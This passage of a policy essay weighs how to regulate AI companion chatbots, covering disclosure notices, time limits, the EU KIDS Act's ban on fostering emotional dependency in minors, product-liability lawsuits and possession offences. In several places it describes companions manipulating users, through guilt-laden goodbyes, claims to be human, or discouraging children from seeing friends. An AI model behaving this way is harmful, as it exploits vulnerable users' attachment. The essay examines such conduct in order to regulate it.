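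American courts may also strike down a ban. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it let Texas require age checks for pornography sites. An age check for sexual role-play would probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on AI friendship. But it would miss much of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* warns that a British age gate tied to sexually explicit features could leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people also use for companionship.

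### Warnings and limits on use

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that all 12 states require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. New York's law, which applies to users of any age, requires this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A company that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $15,000 a day.

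California's SB 243 requires operators to send notices every three hours to users they know are minors, including a reminder to take a break. Companies must also disclose that companions may not be suitable for some minors, which is about as close as these laws come to a cigarette warning. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

ITIF expects users to ignore these notices, as they ignore cookie banners on websites. The notices tell users that a companion isn't human, but Fraser and colleagues report that users typically know this already and become attached anyway. A notice may help someone who is losing touch with reality, and it costs little to provide, but it is unlikely to make much difference to ordinary attachment. Another rule in Washington's law is more useful because it requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whereas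 a notice only contradicts that claim every three hours.

The three-hour interval also looks too long. The man whose five virtual lovers disrupted his sleep and work spent about two hours a day with them, so he would never have seen a second notice. China's internet regulator issued a draft in December 2025 that proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required a guardian's consent before minors could use AI for emotional companionship, and barred companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes the new measures as an attempt to balance social benefits against the risks of overreliance. Experiments support the rule on leaving better than the timer, because they show that manipulative goodbyes from companions keep people talking.

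Compulsory time limits go further than reminders. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2026, would create family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and on the chatbot's memory. ITIF objects that children can open a second account or borrow a friend's, and that parents can already set limits on most platforms. South Korea's experience supports some of this scepticism. From 2011 the country barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., then abolished the rule a decade later, partly because many children had moved to mobile games that it didn't cover.

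There is much wider support for requiring companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. All 12 state laws include this requirement. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide what happens if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. ITIF supports such procedures, though it objects to other parts of these laws.

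From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. This would be some of the first regular public data on the problem. But if one company issues 10,000 referrals and another 1,000, the first may have ten times as many users, or better detection. To interpret the counts, regulators would also need each company's number of users and some check on the cases it missed.

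Most of the state laws also borrow from gambling regulation. They require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from manipulating minors into longer use, for example with points or rewards. Connecticut has a stricter rule, which forbids companies to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model can occasionally produce almost any sentence, and no number of clean tests can prove that it can't. If courts read "is capable of" literally, the law may amount to a ban. A maximum failure rate in a standard test would be a requirement that companies could meet.

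### Dependence as a legal test

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The European Commission proposed one in September, as part of the KIDS Act. It collected comments until 26 November (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and national governments still have to debate the text.

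Article 14 would prohibit design features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the ban would cover both AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

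This test can catch a problem that filters for harmful content miss. Suppose a companion tells a lonely child that it missed her, promises to always be there, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. A filter would probably pass each message, but after three months of them she may be confiding in the companion instead of her sister.

But the test doesn't define when a bond becomes a dependency. Children are attached to friends, grandparents and pets, and feel distress when separated from them. If "emotional dependency" includes any such distress, Article 14 would prohibit most companions that children like. If it requires serious harm, a company would have to predict before release which children would suffer it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, seems to favour a broad reading. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that she said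 chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the proposal more narrowly, as a rule only against design that turns companionship into dependency.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by listing behaviour that providers can test for. A companion would fail if it acts upset when a child says goodbye, claims that nobody else understands her, or discourages her from seeing friends. It could still comfort her after a bad day. Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care, so that providers also have to respond to harms nobody had foreseen. ITIF thinks such duties are too vague, and expects providers to avoid lawsuits by refusing to discuss subjects such as eating disorders or sexuality. A sensible compromise would be to treat providers that pass the published tests as complying until evidence of a new harm appears.

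Article 14 would also prevent chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. This would weaken the bond that memory encourages and stop companies from building up sensitive information about children, but it could also remove a safeguard. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday night and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, a chatbot that can't use the earlier conversation may treat his question as homework.

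The proposal makes an exception for information that is necessary for safety, but companies can't always tell in advance what will be necessary. A girl might say that she has stopped eating lunch, then a week later that she is giving away her guitar, and a careful adult would worry only after hearing both. A company might delete both remarks out of caution, or use the exception to justify keeping everything. One solution would be to store such information separately and let the company use it to detect a crisis but not to make the character more endearing.

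These rules would also affect adults. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) reports that the protections would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. An adult who didn't want to prove her age might get a companion whose memory of her was reset every day. That is milder than losing access, but it could be painful for someone who had relied on the same companion for years.

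### Lawsuits after the harm

Courts can make companies pay for harm without any new law on companions. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first trial over social media addiction. Bernstein reports that the jury based the companies' liability for addicting and harming a minor, K.G.M., on the design of their platforms, not on anyone's speech.

She sees the verdict as confirmation that courts will treat harmful design as a fault in a product. A single verdict can't establish this, because it decides one person's case, other juries may disagree, and judges can overturn it. The judge's decision in November 2025 to let the case go to trial is better evidence of how the law may develop, although it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case also concerned social media, and a platform's design is easier to separate from its users' posts than a companion's design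 is from its replies.

The main ruling on companions comes from Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI's maker. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) explains that the judge let Garcia pursue product claims, including one for failure to warn. The judge also held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had supplied computing infrastructure. The ruling treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

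In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, which left the question open. Bernstein accurately writes that courts have so far declined to treat such output as protected speech, but that is not a ruling that it lacks protection. Because the parties settled, no appeal court will decide the question in this case.

Another federal court has shown how judges might separate product from speech. In a large group of social media cases, it asked whether each feature was more like a physical object or more like ideas and expression. Johnson reports that the plaintiffs could pursue claims over numerous features. The court considered parental controls and obstacles to closing an account, among other features. By this method, a companion app that hides its delete button has a faulty product feature.

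A companion that says "I missed you" is harder to classify, because the words are both expression and a feature that keeps people talking. Morgan points out in *Addiction and Expression* that American legislatures have always regulated addictive products such as tobacco, but the First Amendment protects books, films and games almost completely from rules about their content. Bernstein argues that flattery and humanlike design are functional, so courts should judge rules about them more leniently. That is plausible for rules about a synthetic voice or a daily streak, but less so for rules about what a character may say. A rule against false statements that keep paying customers from leaving might fare better in court, since governments already restrict misleading advertising.

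Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025), in *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, suggest a way around part of this problem. Courts would hold a company liable for harm to a minor if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to identify minors and treat them accordingly. Companies wouldn't necessarily have to ban minors. They could instead switch on private settings for them or ask for a parent's consent. The authors argue this would mitigate the free-speech problem and avoid Section 230, the federal law that often protects websites from liability for what their users post. They also think courts are harder than legislatures for an industry to influence.

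Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records, such as the results of retention tests. But they come after the harm, and plaintiffs have to show that the companion caused it, which is very hard with suicide. Even a plaintiff who wins might collect little if the company is bankrupt. Legislators could require companion companies to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to ask about safety before anyone was hurt.

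### Moral panic or public health crisis

ITIF sees talk of "addiction" as the latest in a long series of alarms about television, video games and social media. In *Moral Panic or Public Health Crisis?*, Lawrence and Yan (2025) give a longer list of things that have worried parents and politicians over the past century, including music, meat, slot machines, opioid painkillers and tobacco. Some of these fears now look silly, but others were justified, and governments acted only after an industry had done enormous damage and become too powerful to control easily. Lawrence and Yan don't say which kind the current fear is, though they say they have views.

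History alone can't answer the question, because it offers precedents to both sides, such as comic books for critics and cigarettes for campaigners. The useful part of their article is its lessons from drugs and gambling. They point out that standards of proof differ between scientific fields, and often between science and courts or legislatures. A civil jury normally decides whether something is more likely than not, while a scientist usually wants much stronger evidence before announcing an effect. So even if ITIF is right that research hasn't established chatbot addiction, a legislature can still be right to act on the risk.

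They also warn that an industry can distort research as well as politics. This is a good reason to fund independent studies, which ITIF also supports, but not to assume every reassuring result is false. The British trial that found no effect of warmth on average mental health also produced some of the most worrying evidence about attachment.

Campaigners can distort evidence as well. Bernstein says companions are accelerating an epidemic of loneliness, and cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. But the figure was already down to 40 minutes in 2020, according to the US Surgeon General's report on loneliness, so nearly all of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed, and the pandemic accounts for some of it. Companions may still make loneliness worse, but this decline isn't evidence that they do.

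The more harm a control would do if the fear behind it proved wrong, the more evidence a government should need before imposing it. A rule against manipulative goodbyes would take almost nothing from users even if those goodbyes were harmless, whereas a ban would do a lot of harm if companions help many isolated teenagers. Lawrence and Yan add that the state's interest in protecting health is particularly strong for children, which may justify acting on weaker evidence. But that interest doesn't help a legislator judge whether a particular teenager is safer with or without a companion.

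### Prescriptions and possession offences

Prescriptions suit drugs because a doctor can choose a dose, watch for side effects and stop the treatment. A doctor couldn't choose a dose of an AI companion with much confidence, because nobody has established the right amount or what to measure. The company might also change the model a week after the doctor prescribed it. And people often turn to chatbots because they can't get an appointment, so requiring a prescription would exclude many of the people who most want someone to talk to.

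Prescriptions make more sense for a chatbot sold by its maker as a treatment for depression, because the patient has a diagnosis and the doctor can check whether the patient improves. For companions sold for company, providers could instead adopt the medical practice of informed consent. Lawrence and Yan note that medicine requires far more than ordinary consumer consent before anyone deliberately alters a patient's mental pathways, even for the patient's benefit. A provider that wanted to test a more emotionally intense character could explain the known risks in plain words, ask users to opt in, and let them return to the old version. The explanation would have to be short, because few people would read another page of terms and conditions.

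Possession offences would be much worse. Lawrence and Yan conclude that regulating the users of addictive products, instead of the products' design or the harm users suffer, often backfires in unfair ways. Police looking for an illegal companion would also have to search people's phones, and the evidence would be their most intimate conversations. A teenager in trouble might hide her chats from her parents or a doctor for fear of a criminal record, just as some drug users avoid calling an ambulance when a friend overdoses.

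One argument for punishing drug users is that the police can't easily find the suppliers. Most people who use AI companions get them from companies with offices, bank accounts and apps in the two main stores, so a government can act against the supplier directly. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would do this by making it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. A 16-year-old who got past the age check would commit no offence under it. People who run a model on their own computers have no such supplier, and for them a government would do better to fund advice and treatment than to search their devices.
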